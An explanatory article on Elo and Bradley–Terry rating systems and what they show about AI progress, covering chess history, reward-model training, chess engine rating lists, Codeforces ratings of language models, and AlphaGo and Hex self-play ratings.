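# Elo ratings as a measure of AI progress, from chess engines to Chatbot Arena

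## How Elo and Bradley–Terry turn results into ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's expected score against the other, which is the average result per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master in Milwaukee, worked the method out for American tournament players around 1960, and many other games and sports have since adopted it. AI researchers now use Elo ratings, or close relatives of them, to compare chess and Go programs, place AI systems among human contestants in programming competitions, and rank chatbots by public vote. People often cite a rising rating as evidence of progress in AI, but how good that evidence is depends on where the ratings come from.

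### The problem in chess

A tournament table ranks only its own players, but a national federation has to compare thousands of members, most of whom never meet, using their results against opponents of very different strength. In the 1950s the US Chess Federation used a system by Kenneth Harkness. For most events, the system took the average rating of a player's opponents, added 50 points for each win, subtracted 50 for each loss, and averaged that figure with the player's other recent performances.

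Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that the formula can lower a player's rating after a perfect score and raise it after a loss in every game. Suppose a 2200 player wins all five games against opponents who average 1700. The formula gives 1700 + 250 = 1950, so the player's rating falls. A 1200 player who loses all five games to the same opponents gets 1700 − 250 = 1450, so that player's rating rises.

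In 1959 the president of the US Chess Federation named a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's rating system. Elo designed a new system on the assumption that a player's performances vary around an average along a bell-shaped normal curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points. The gap between two players' performances then also follows a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, and the area under one tail gives the chance that the weaker player performs better. The US Chess Federation has used Elo's system since 1960, and FIDE, the world federation, adopted it in 1970.

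What most people now call the Elo formula came later. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails and needs no printed table. In the 1986 edition of his book, Elo reported that both federations had moved to the logistic formula when they computerised their ratings. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) sets out the current American rules, which use it. However, the conversion table in FIDE's regulations (FIDE, 2023) still gives an expected score of 0.92 for a gap of 400 points, which is Elo's normal-curve value, while the logistic curve gives 0.91. The two curves nearly agree for well-matched players, but at a gap of 600 points the normal curve makes the favourite's odds about 58 to 1 and the logistic curve about 31 to 1.

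### The formula and the update

For players A and B with ratings R_a and R_b, the logistic formula gives A's expected score as

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))`

| A's lead in points | A's expected score | Odds in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

An expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. A score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The rating gap determines the expected score but not the number of draws.

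After a game, the player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

`R' = R + K(S − E)`

S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. If a 1600 player meets an 1800 player and K = 20, the 1600 player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. A win adds 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, to that player's rating. A draw adds about 5, because half a point is more than the expected 0.24, and a loss subtracts about 5. If the opponent has the same K, their rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

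This rule tends to shrink rating errors. If the player rated 1600 plays at 1700 strength, the true expected score against an 1800 player is 0.36, and the rating climbs by 20 × (0.36 − 0.24), or 2.4 points per game on average. The climb slows as the rating nears 1700, where the rating then moves up and down only by chance.

A larger K makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them noisier. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for most adults, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. In the American system, K is 800 divided by the sum of the games in the current event and an "effective" number of earlier games, which is capped at 50. The 800 comes from Elo's derivation, in which K is 800 divided by the number of games behind the old rating. By that formula, Elo's original American value of 32 corresponds to a rating based on about 25 games, and a K of 10 to one based on about 80.

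### Bradley–Terry: the same curve, fitted all at once

Statisticians had the logistic version before chess did. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons of any kind, in which each competitor i has one positive strength π_i and beats competitor j with probability

`P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)`

Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the model in 1929, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. To see that it is Elo's curve, write each strength π as e^x and divide through by the top line. The probability becomes

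`1 / (1 + e^−(x_i − x_j))`

which is the Elo formula with e in place of 10 and no 400. Since 10^(d/400) equals e^(d/173.7), one unit of x is worth 173.7 Elo points. ICCF (2025), the federation for correspondence chess, uses that very factor to convert between the two scales.

The two methods part ways in how they find the numbers. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model starts with all the results together. For any proposed set of strengths, the model gives a probability for each result that actually occurred, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood:

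`L = ∏ P(i beats j)^w_ij`

Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and the product runs over every ordered pair. The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of strengths that maximizes L. With those strengths, each competitor's expected number of wins across all its games equals its actual number.

Elo's update is a small part of the same calculation. The slope of a single game's log-likelihood with respect to A's strength is S − E, so adding K(S − E) to A's rating is a short step in the direction that makes that game's result more likely. Elo takes one such step after each game and never revisits earlier games, while the full Bradley–Terry fit keeps adjusting the ratings on all the games until no further step raises the likelihood.

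Elo's chain of small updates suits chess players, who improve and decline, because it makes a result from ten years ago count for less than one from last month. A language model with fixed weights stays the same until its developer releases a new version, and it can play any number of games at once, as Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student, pointed out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The order of its results therefore carries no information, but Elo's final ratings depend on it. For this reason, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley–Terry fit to its Elo scores, and Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023.

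The basic model doesn't allow for draws. The usual fix is to count a draw as half a win for each side, but Ameli and colleagues give ties their own probability because people comparing chatbots declare so many of them. A competitor that wins every game has no finite strength, since a higher number always fits a perfect record better. A chain of games must also link every competitor to every other, forming a rating pool, because the fit can't compare competitors in unconnected pools.

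### What the numbers mean

Only the differences between ratings have meaning, because adding 1,000 points to everyone in a pool leaves every prediction unchanged. To publish a list of ratings, somebody therefore has to fix either the average or the rating of one competitor, called the anchor. Elo set the level of a strong club player at 2000 because American chess already did, and he said that other numbers would have worked. Ratings of 2000 in two different pools can't be compared unless some competitors have played in both.

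Equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal factors. Every 200 points multiplies them by 3.16 and every 400 points by 10, so going from 1000 to 1400 improves the odds by the same factor as going from 2800 to 3200. Elo converted some typical ratings back into plain ratios to show how quickly these factors compound. If a novice is 1, an expert is 316 and a world champion is about 17,780. Elo thought players would prefer the ordinary scale because most of them are "certainly not flattered by the direct ratios". A straight line on a chart of ratings over time therefore means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether skill in any other sense is also growing steadily.

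Multiplying the odds assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C by a margin the ratings predict. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 games against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 games in 100. If A wins only 75, no three ratings can reproduce all three results. The maximum-likelihood fit spaces the players 131 points apart and predicts about 68, 68 and 82 wins, an error of about 7 games in each pairing. These results still satisfy a looser condition that Ameli and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C as often as it beats B. The errors are much larger when results run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors or some contests between Go programs. If the circle is perfectly symmetrical, all three players get the same rating, and the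 model predicts an even score in matches that the same side always wins.

### Uncertainty, teams and the choice of method

A plain Elo rating has no error bar, so a newcomer's 1500 after six games looks the same as a veteran's 1500 after six hundred. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called this the fundamental weakness of Elo's system. His Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each rating a rating deviation, which works as a standard deviation. A player rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between about 1400 and 1600. The deviation shrinks as the player completes more games and grows during inactivity. When a player's deviation is large, their own rating changes more after each result and their opponent's changes less, because beating someone of uncertain strength is weak evidence. Glicko also adjusts the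 expected score for this uncertainty. Against a newcomer with a deviation of 350, it shrinks a 200-point lead to about 134 points, which lowers the favourite's expected score from 76% to 68%.

Another difficulty is rating individual players from the results of team games. TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for online gaming, also keeps an average and an uncertainty for each player. It models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances and uses the team's result to adjust each member's rating, with larger adjustments for players whose skill is less certain.

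In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method, which simulates random moves between models that tend towards the winners. They used two datasets. The one from Chatbot Arena had 57 models and 244,978 comparisons, unevenly spread, with as few as 954 for one model and 30,416 for another. The other, SLAM, had 11 models and 2,858 comparisons in nearly equal shares. The researchers first measured how often each method ranked A above B and B above C when A had mostly beaten B and B had mostly beaten C. Then they fitted each method to three quarters of the data and predicted the wins in the rest, measuring the overlap between predicted and actual wins with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

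| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, although it predicted best on the Arena data. Its accuracy was sensitive to the choice of K, and two runs on the SLAM data ranked a pair of models differently even though each used 10,000 random orderings of the results. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others.

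The objection to Elo is convincing, but the preference for Glicko over Bradley–Terry is less so. That preference rests largely on the F1 scores, and the researchers attribute Bradley–Terry's low score to its overrating of dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each competitor's total score in the data used to fit it, so it should not greatly overrate a model with that many games. Some other detail, perhaps the handling of ties, may explain the low F1 score. The choice of method matters less for the ranking than the table suggests, since the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings of the Arena models had a correlation of 0.94.

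### Reward models

The Bradley–Terry model also sits inside the training of many chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score r, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The competitors are now single answers, and their strengths come out of a network that reads the text, so that it can score answers nobody has compared. For each pair, training lowers the loss

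`−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)`

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic curve once more. The loss is simply the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the person made, and minimising its sum over all pairs is maximum likelihood. A reward gap of 1 gives σ(1) = 0.73, a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and on the chess scale it is worth about 174 Elo points. If the person did prefer that answer the loss is 0.31, and if not it is 1.31. As with chess ratings, a reward of 5 means nothing alone: adding the same constant to the scores of both answers leaves the loss unchanged.

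## Chess engines and Codeforces: machines rated on human scales

Chess has the longest record of machines rated on a human scale. In its best-known event, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, but *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) points out that this result does not imply that Deep Blue had the higher rating. The score was 3½ to 2½, or 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. With only six games, that estimate is uncertain by well over 100 points in either direction.

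A better record comes from SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose members have played programs against each other at tournament speed since 1984. The leading program on its list had 2755 points in January 2003, according to ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003). In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851, and the human record in AI Impacts' figures is still the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. By July 2020 the leading program on the SSDF list had 3558 points.

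AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the top year-end rating on the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose in a roughly straight line, and the largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress. SSDF moved some programs from a 1200 MHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one that year, and the average program gained 120 points. But a much stronger version of Rybka arrived at the same time, and ratings also jumped on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so new hardware explains only part of the rise.

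The strongest program of recent years is Stockfish, which volunteers develop and give away. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18, released in January.

### Why engine lists drift from the human scale

Games between programs determine only the differences between their ratings. To align its list with human ratings, SSDF also had programs play several hundred serious tournament games against people. The resulting scale was Swedish, and SSDF thought American ratings ran about 150 points higher. By about 1995 it was finding it hard to arrange meaningful games against people because the programs had become too strong.

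The Chessprogramming wiki lists seven corrections that SSDF made between 1985 and 2000. Each lowered the programs' ratings, and together they took off about 280 points. SSDF made the last and largest, a cut of 100 points, because the top programs looked too strong compared with people.

One likely reason is that ratings from games between engines overstate differences on the human scale, which Larry Kaufman treats as known in *elo ratings in stockfish*. In the discussion that De Billoëz (2026) started in *Real engine ELO*, John Kominek, who tests engines as a hobby, suggested that this happens because strong human players often accept a quick draw against weaker ones and so score less than the formula predicts, while engines play on. If engine games widened every gap by a fifth, a program 500 points stronger than the last one to play people would appear 600 points stronger, and the error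 would grow with each new generation.

Nobody can now correct the error by playing engines against humans again. The Stockfish developers call rating their program on a human scale an "almost impossible task", because a human would have to play it until they had at least a handful of wins and draws. A player rated 1,000 points lower has an expected score of 0.3%, or about one draw in 160 games.

Each engine list therefore has its own rating level. Stockfish 18 appears on two lists in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*; one in Schüle (2026), *CEGT*; one by the German tester Stefan Pohl (2026); and one in the Computer Chess Index (2026).

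| List | Conditions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Fischer random chess (shuffled back rows), 40 moves in 2 minutes | 4093 |
| Pohl | Openings chosen to reduce draws, 30 minutes a game plus 5 seconds a move | 3875 |
| Banks | The Chess324 set of starting positions | 3829 |
| Computer Chess Index | Its slowest time control | 3665 |
| Schüle | 10 minutes a game plus 5 seconds a move | 3612 |

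The highest and lowest figures are 481 points apart, whereas Rybka in 2006 was only 51 points above Kasparov. Each list predicts results only within its own pool, so none of the figures is wrong. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, to stop people from reading them as human ratings. He chose his 3905 for Stockfish 19 himself, as an anchor.

### How much of the gain came from faster computers

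SSDF's straight line reflects both better programs and faster computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered prize money for an experiment to separate the two effects. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports a test of Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor. Both programs had the same thinking time, enough to search about 17.5 million positions per move. On a Pentium of its own era, Rebel had searched about 90,000.

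Rebel lost 1,893 of the 1,911 games and drew the other 18, which put it about 941 points below Stockfish 13. Stockfish was rated 3630 under these conditions, so Rebel came out at 2689 on modern hardware, compared with 2415 on the Pentium. The faster computer therefore accounted for 274 (23%) of the 1,215 points between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one, and better software accounted for the other 77%.

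That calculation takes the difference between ratings from two different pools. The 2415 comes from SSDF's 1996 list, before the 100-point cut, and the 3630 comes from CCRL. Taking 100 points off Rebel's old rating would raise the hardware share to 28%. The match result's uncertainty of 63 points either way matters about as much. Software still accounts for most of the gain on any of these figures.

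Over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed more equally. hippke also tested Stockfish 3, from 2013, with eight times as much computing power, roughly what eight years of new hardware had brought. It gained 189 points, half of the 379 points separating it from Stockfish 13 on the CCRL list. Stockfish's own tests put the gap at 631 points, which would lower the hardware share to 30%, but they exaggerated the difference because they pit new versions of the engine against old ones.

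The split between hardware and software depends on the period because each doubling of computing power adds fewer points than the one before. In comments on these tests, hippke put the gain at about 300 points per doubling when a program has very little computing power, falling to about 30 after ten doublings. Rebel gained 274 points from a speed-up of nearly 200 times, or between seven and eight doublings, which is about 36 points per doubling. Stockfish 3 gained 63 points per doubling over three doublings. Over a longer period, an old program goes through more of the later doublings that add few points, so software accounts for a larger share of the progress.

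Some of that share comes from better use of large computers rather than better ideas about chess, and a single percentage can't separate the two. Rebel's programmer had no reason to make it good at using 17.5 million positions per move. Christiano therefore asked for a second test, with the new program slowed to the old computer's speed, to show how much better it is at the job Rebel was built for.

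### What the straight line means

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess engines' Elo ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Writing for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten noted that computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for over 30 years while Elo ratings rose only linearly. If designing machines works like chess, a machine's rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly.

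Some readers replied that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in quality, since every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Felten answered in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that changing the scale can always turn a straight line into an exponential, so the question is which scale is natural. He chose Elo because the US Chess Federation divides its players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to sort club players by Elo, but it doesn't show that equal steps in rating are equal amounts of intelligence. A commenter objected that results only put players in order and that any number attached to the order is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess".

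The diminishing returns in hippke's tests are real and don't depend on choosing between Elo and its exponential, since the same program gains less from each doubling of its speed. Their implications for AI depend on how much a small gain in skill is worth. The essayist Gwern addresses that question in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a response to similar arguments by the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. Naam had argued that designing a better mind gets harder so quickly that self-improvement would fizzle out. One of Gwern's replies is that small advantages on each decision add up over a long series of decisions, and he uses chess as an example. In 2016 the engine Komodo had a rating of 3358, against Carlsen's peak of 2882. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

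The sum is right if every game has a winner. With a 94% chance of winning each game, the chance of losing three or more out of five is

`10(0.06)³(0.94)² + 5(0.06)⁴(0.94) + (0.06)⁵ ≈ 0.002`

But an expected score counts each draw as half a win. If Carlsen never wins and gets his 6% entirely from draws, Komodo wins 88% of the games and draws 12%. It fails to win a five-game match only if it draws all five games, which has a probability of 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. In that case, Komodo wins fewer single games than Gwern says, but even more of the matches.

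A more serious problem is that the two ratings come from different pools, so nobody has measured the 476-point gap between them. The argument holds without the exact number, though, because a player with any large advantage in each game is almost certain to win a match.

Felten's and Gwern's points are compatible, because returns to computing power can shrink while the remaining gains still decide who wins. An intelligence explosion would also require that machines better at designing machines speed up the next round of design enough to offset the rising difficulty. Chess ratings provide no evidence about that, because a chess program's victories don't improve its successor.

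### The rating of perfect chess

Felten also predicted that the line would soon flatten, because programs were approaching perfect play. His example in CITP's post is a player, Alice, who errs on 1% of her moves in games of 50 moves. She averages one error every two games, so Felten assumes that half of her games are error-free. She scores evenly against a perfect opponent in those games, so she gets at least 25% of the points even if she loses all the others. By the Elo formula, a score of 25% means a gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points. If her errors fall at random, however, 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of her games are error-free, and the gap is at most about 145 points.

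Most experts believe that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. If so, the gap depends on how often the weaker player holds the draw. A player who draws a fraction d of the games and loses the rest scores d/2, which gives a gap of

`400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)`

A player who reliably draws half their games against an opponent, however strong, can trail that opponent by at most 191 Elo points. The limit is 382 points for a player who draws one game in five, and 798 for one who draws one in fifty.

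Ken Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, uses this reasoning in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) to put the ceiling at 3500 to 3600. He assumes that a top engine of the time, slightly randomised so that opponents can't exploit its habits, would score 10–15% against any strategy. Stockfish was then rated 3226 by TCEC, an engine championship whose ratings Regan considered closer to the human scale than CCRL's. Adding the gap of about 300 to 380 points implied by a 10–15% score gives his range. He got similar results by extrapolating the relation between human players' ratings and the size of their errors down to zero error.

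Engines have since passed that range on the same TCEC list, where Chessdom's *New record* reports Stockfish at 3707. Either Regan's premise overestimated the engines of 2017, or the list's ratings have drifted upwards since. We can't tell which without games against people.

Felten's prediction of a flat line "within a few years" has been more accurate than the Stockfish developers' own figures suggest, though growth has only slowed considerably, not stopped. In 2021 the developers reported gains of about 80 points a year over the previous five years. In the slowest games on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 66 points a year between November 2018 and July 2021 (170 in total), but only 22 a year between then and January 2026 (102 in total).

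Even the remaining growth depends on how people test the engines. Stockfish's developers report that top engines draw nearly 100% of their games against each other from balanced openings. Testers therefore start from positions that already favour one side and have each engine play both sides. In the latest results from Pohl, White won 14,243 games and Black won 41. The winner is the engine that more often wins as White and draws as Black. This method reveals differences in skill that no longer show in ordinary chess, but the rating gaps it produces would shrink if the same engines started from the normal position.

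In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), ChessBase co-founder Frederic Friedel puts the limit at about 4000. He reasons that a program of that strength can steer any game to a draw, so an equally strong opponent cannot beat it. This argument supports a ceiling, but he gives no calculation for placing it at 4000. Sixteen engines already have ratings above 4000 on the Fischer random list in Banks, although shuffled starting positions may allow more wins than the normal one.

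Contributors to online forums have argued for much higher bounds on the rating of perfect play. Suppose a player chooses at random among three sensible moves each turn, only one of which keeps the draw. Over 40 moves, the player would draw against perfect play with probability (1/3)⁴⁰, so the gap is at most about 7,750 points. Carlsen is surely stronger than that player, so perfect play rates no higher than about 10,600. Extending the trends in engines' draw rates and search depth gives roughly 5,200 and 6,900. The 10,600 figure is a very loose upper limit, consistent even with a true value of 3600, and the other two extend trends far beyond the data.

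Perfect play has no single rating, because the rating depends on the opponents. A perfect player never turns a draw into a loss or a win into a draw, but a drawn position usually offers several moves that keep the draw. One perfect player might pick among them at random, drift into passive positions and draw nearly every game against Stockfish, while another might pick whichever move Stockfish finds hardest to answer and win often. Peter Gerdes made this objection in a comment on *Truth From Zero?*, and Regan replied that his estimate doesn't rely on perfect play and that a single program scoring more than 90% against the randomised engine would refute it.

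Kominek's experiments, in the discussion with De Billoëz, show the same dependence among real programs. He rated several versions of Stockfish mainly by their results against slower copies of themselves. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000 with no sign of a limit, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600, although the newer versions would easily beat the older ones. From version 12 onwards, even the slowed-down copies could always draw from some of the starting positions, which limited the rating gap between them and the faster copies.

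A ceiling on chess ratings does not necessarily imply a ceiling in other fields. Chess has fixed rules, a best possible result and, apparently, a wide margin for small errors before a draw becomes a loss. Regan notes that in Go and shogi, where draws are rare, programs were already rated more than 1,500 points above the best people by 2017, compared with fewer than 700 in chess. Open-ended work such as proving theorems always has harder problems to try.

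### Codeforces: ratings without entering the contest

Codeforces, a site that runs timed programming contests, keeps its ratings tied to human performance because people still take part in every contest. Its rating system treats the final standings as a set of two-player games in which each contestant beats everyone who finishes lower. The Elo formula gives the chance that one contestant finishes above another, and adding up these chances over the whole field gives each contestant's expected place. Contestants who place higher than expected gain points.

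A developer can use the same rule to rate a model on contests it never entered. The model writes programs for the problems of a past contest, and the developer runs them on the test cases and ranks the score among those of the human contestants. The model's rating for that contest is the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place. If 1,000 people rated 1500 took part and 91 of them did better than the model, its rating would be about 1900, because someone rated 400 points higher is expected to lose to one opponent in eleven. Developers combine many contests to reduce the noise.

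OpenAI used this method in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) to rate its chatbot GPT-4o at 808 and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, at 1673. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a rating of 2724 for o1's successor, o3, above 99.8% of human contestants. The 1,051-point difference implies odds of more than 400 to 1 that o3 would finish ahead of o1. In February 2026 Google reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Only a few people have exceeded that rating, although the very best have reached about 4000. Developers have released stronger models since, so 3455 is best read as a lower limit on the top AI rating at the end of 2026.

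The number of attempts can change these ratings by hundreds of points. OpenAI let its models submit ten programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. People can also resubmit, but they lose points for each failure. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that the rating of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from about 1800 with one attempt to about 2300 with ten. Two models' ratings are therefore comparable only if both models had the same number of attempts and the same tools.

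Contamination is easier to deal with. Solutions to old contests are online, and a model may have memorised them in training. In 2023 the programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before its training cutoff and none of ten newer ones. OpenAI tested o3 only on contests held after its training data ended. Codeforces keeps running new contests, so anyone can repeat the check.

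A single rating also averages over different kinds of problem. Zheng and colleagues found that models did well on problems that required a known technique and careful coding, and badly on those that depended on one unusual observation. In mid-2025, no model they tested solved any of the hardest problems, those rated above 3000, in one attempt. That result is out of date if Google's figure of 3455 is right. Codeforces rates a problem so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it, and a contestant rated 3455 should solve a 3000-rated problem about 93% of the time.

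Codeforces can rate a model against human contestants only if they sometimes beat it. A model that came first in every contest would have no finite rating, like a chess player with a perfect record. To rate such a model, Codeforces would need harder problems or other models as opponents. If it relied on other models, its ratings could drift from the human scale, as the chess lists did.

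## Go, Hex and oversight games: ratings from machines playing machines

Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Since then, their ratings have come mostly from games against each other, which makes Go a good case for examining what such ratings measure.

### The AlphaGo ratings

DeepMind published Elo ratings with each version of AlphaGo. For the first version, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament between several AlphaGo variants and five older programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, a score too one-sided to give more than a rough estimate of the rating gap. Games in which the opponent started with four free moves are more informative. AlphaGo won 77% of these against Crazy Stone, a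 strong commercial program, so Crazy Stone was about 210 points behind even with the free moves. The ratings also included games against Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost a formal match to AlphaGo 5–0.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned entirely by self-play, or games against versions of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues plotted its learning curve in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by having successive versions play each other at 0.4 seconds per move and fitting ratings to the results. To put the curve on the same scale as the 2016 ratings, they added games against older programs and held those programs' ratings at their 2016 values. A separate tournament at five seconds per move gave the final ratings. The fitting software, BayesElo, uses the Bradley–Terry model but starts from a mild assumption that ratings lie close together, so even a program with a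 perfect score gets a finite rating.

| Program | Rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3055 | |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87%. In a separate 100-game match, with two hours per player, Zero scored 89%, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points. Chance could easily account for the difference. The paper prints the rating formula with e in place of 10, but this must be a slip, because that version would have predicted a score of only 69%.

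Larger gaps are harder to test. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, so the gap was probably at least 600 points, but the result doesn't show how much larger it was.

DeepMind then generalised the method to chess and shogi as well as Go in a new program, AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) plotted its Elo rating from games at one second per move and tested it in 100-game matches at a minute per move. AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, a lead of 70 points. Against Stockfish it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, but its lead was only 100 points because frequent draws keep rating gaps in chess small.

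### Self-play bias

The 89–11 match supports the rating gap between Master and Zero, two neighbouring programs, but it can't validate the whole scale, because both used the same network design, learning algorithm and search. Silver and colleagues added AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the tournament data because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those ten games loosely link the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee to those of human players. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes entirely from games between programs.

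The bias can arise from the way self-play selects improvements. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the current best if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. A 55% score is worth 35 Elo points. Some of the changes behind such a score help against any opponent, while others exploit a weakness in the previous version and don't help against opponents without it. The ratings count both kinds equally and add them up over many versions. Related programs may also share weaknesses, and games between them won't expose a weakness that none of them can exploit.

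The effect can be large. Stockfish's own tests showed about two thirds more progress than a rating list that included other engines. DeepMind kept the AlphaGo programs private, so outsiders couldn't make the same comparison for Go.

### Hex, with perfect play as the anchor

In a small enough game, researchers can measure programs against perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones fixed its rating at zero on every board, so every other rating measures the distance from perfect play. Opponents swapped colours between games, so no player could average more than an even score against MoHex.

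Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the neural network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, about 700 million in total. The best snapshots scored evenly against MoHex.

For each board size, Jones then plotted the highest rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve is flat at first, at the level of random play. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and goes flat again at zero. The rising part follows

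`rating = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4400`

with compute in arithmetic operations and board size as the length of a side. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 points. Adding one row and column to the board costs 430 points, and making them up takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times, as much compute. From 3×3 to 9×9, the compute needed for perfect play grows more than 100,000-fold.

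Doubling the compute adds 500 × log₁₀(2), or about 150 points, which gives a program about a 70% chance of beating one with half as much. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it with a toy game that Paul Christiano suggested. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two thirds of the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model with compute as the strength. Ten times the compute is worth 400 points in the toy game, compared with the 500 measured in Hex. Jones suggests that a Hex program might likewise have a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, but says the match may be a coincidence.

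All of these models are closely related, so self-play bias could have exaggerated the rating differences between them. Jones checked for a related problem by rating every snapshot only on its games against a single top program, 64,000 for each. The results were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of 600 points instead of 510. If chains of games between similar snapshots had inflated the original ratings, the direct games should have given a shallower slope. The check doesn't rule out a weakness shared by every model, but the best models scored evenly against MoHex, which makes such a weakness unlikely for them.

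Because the rise was straight, Jones could also use curves fitted to the small boards alone to predict the curves for larger boards, and the error fell rapidly as he included more sizes. He saw no sudden jumps of the kind that might come from a model learning a key idea.

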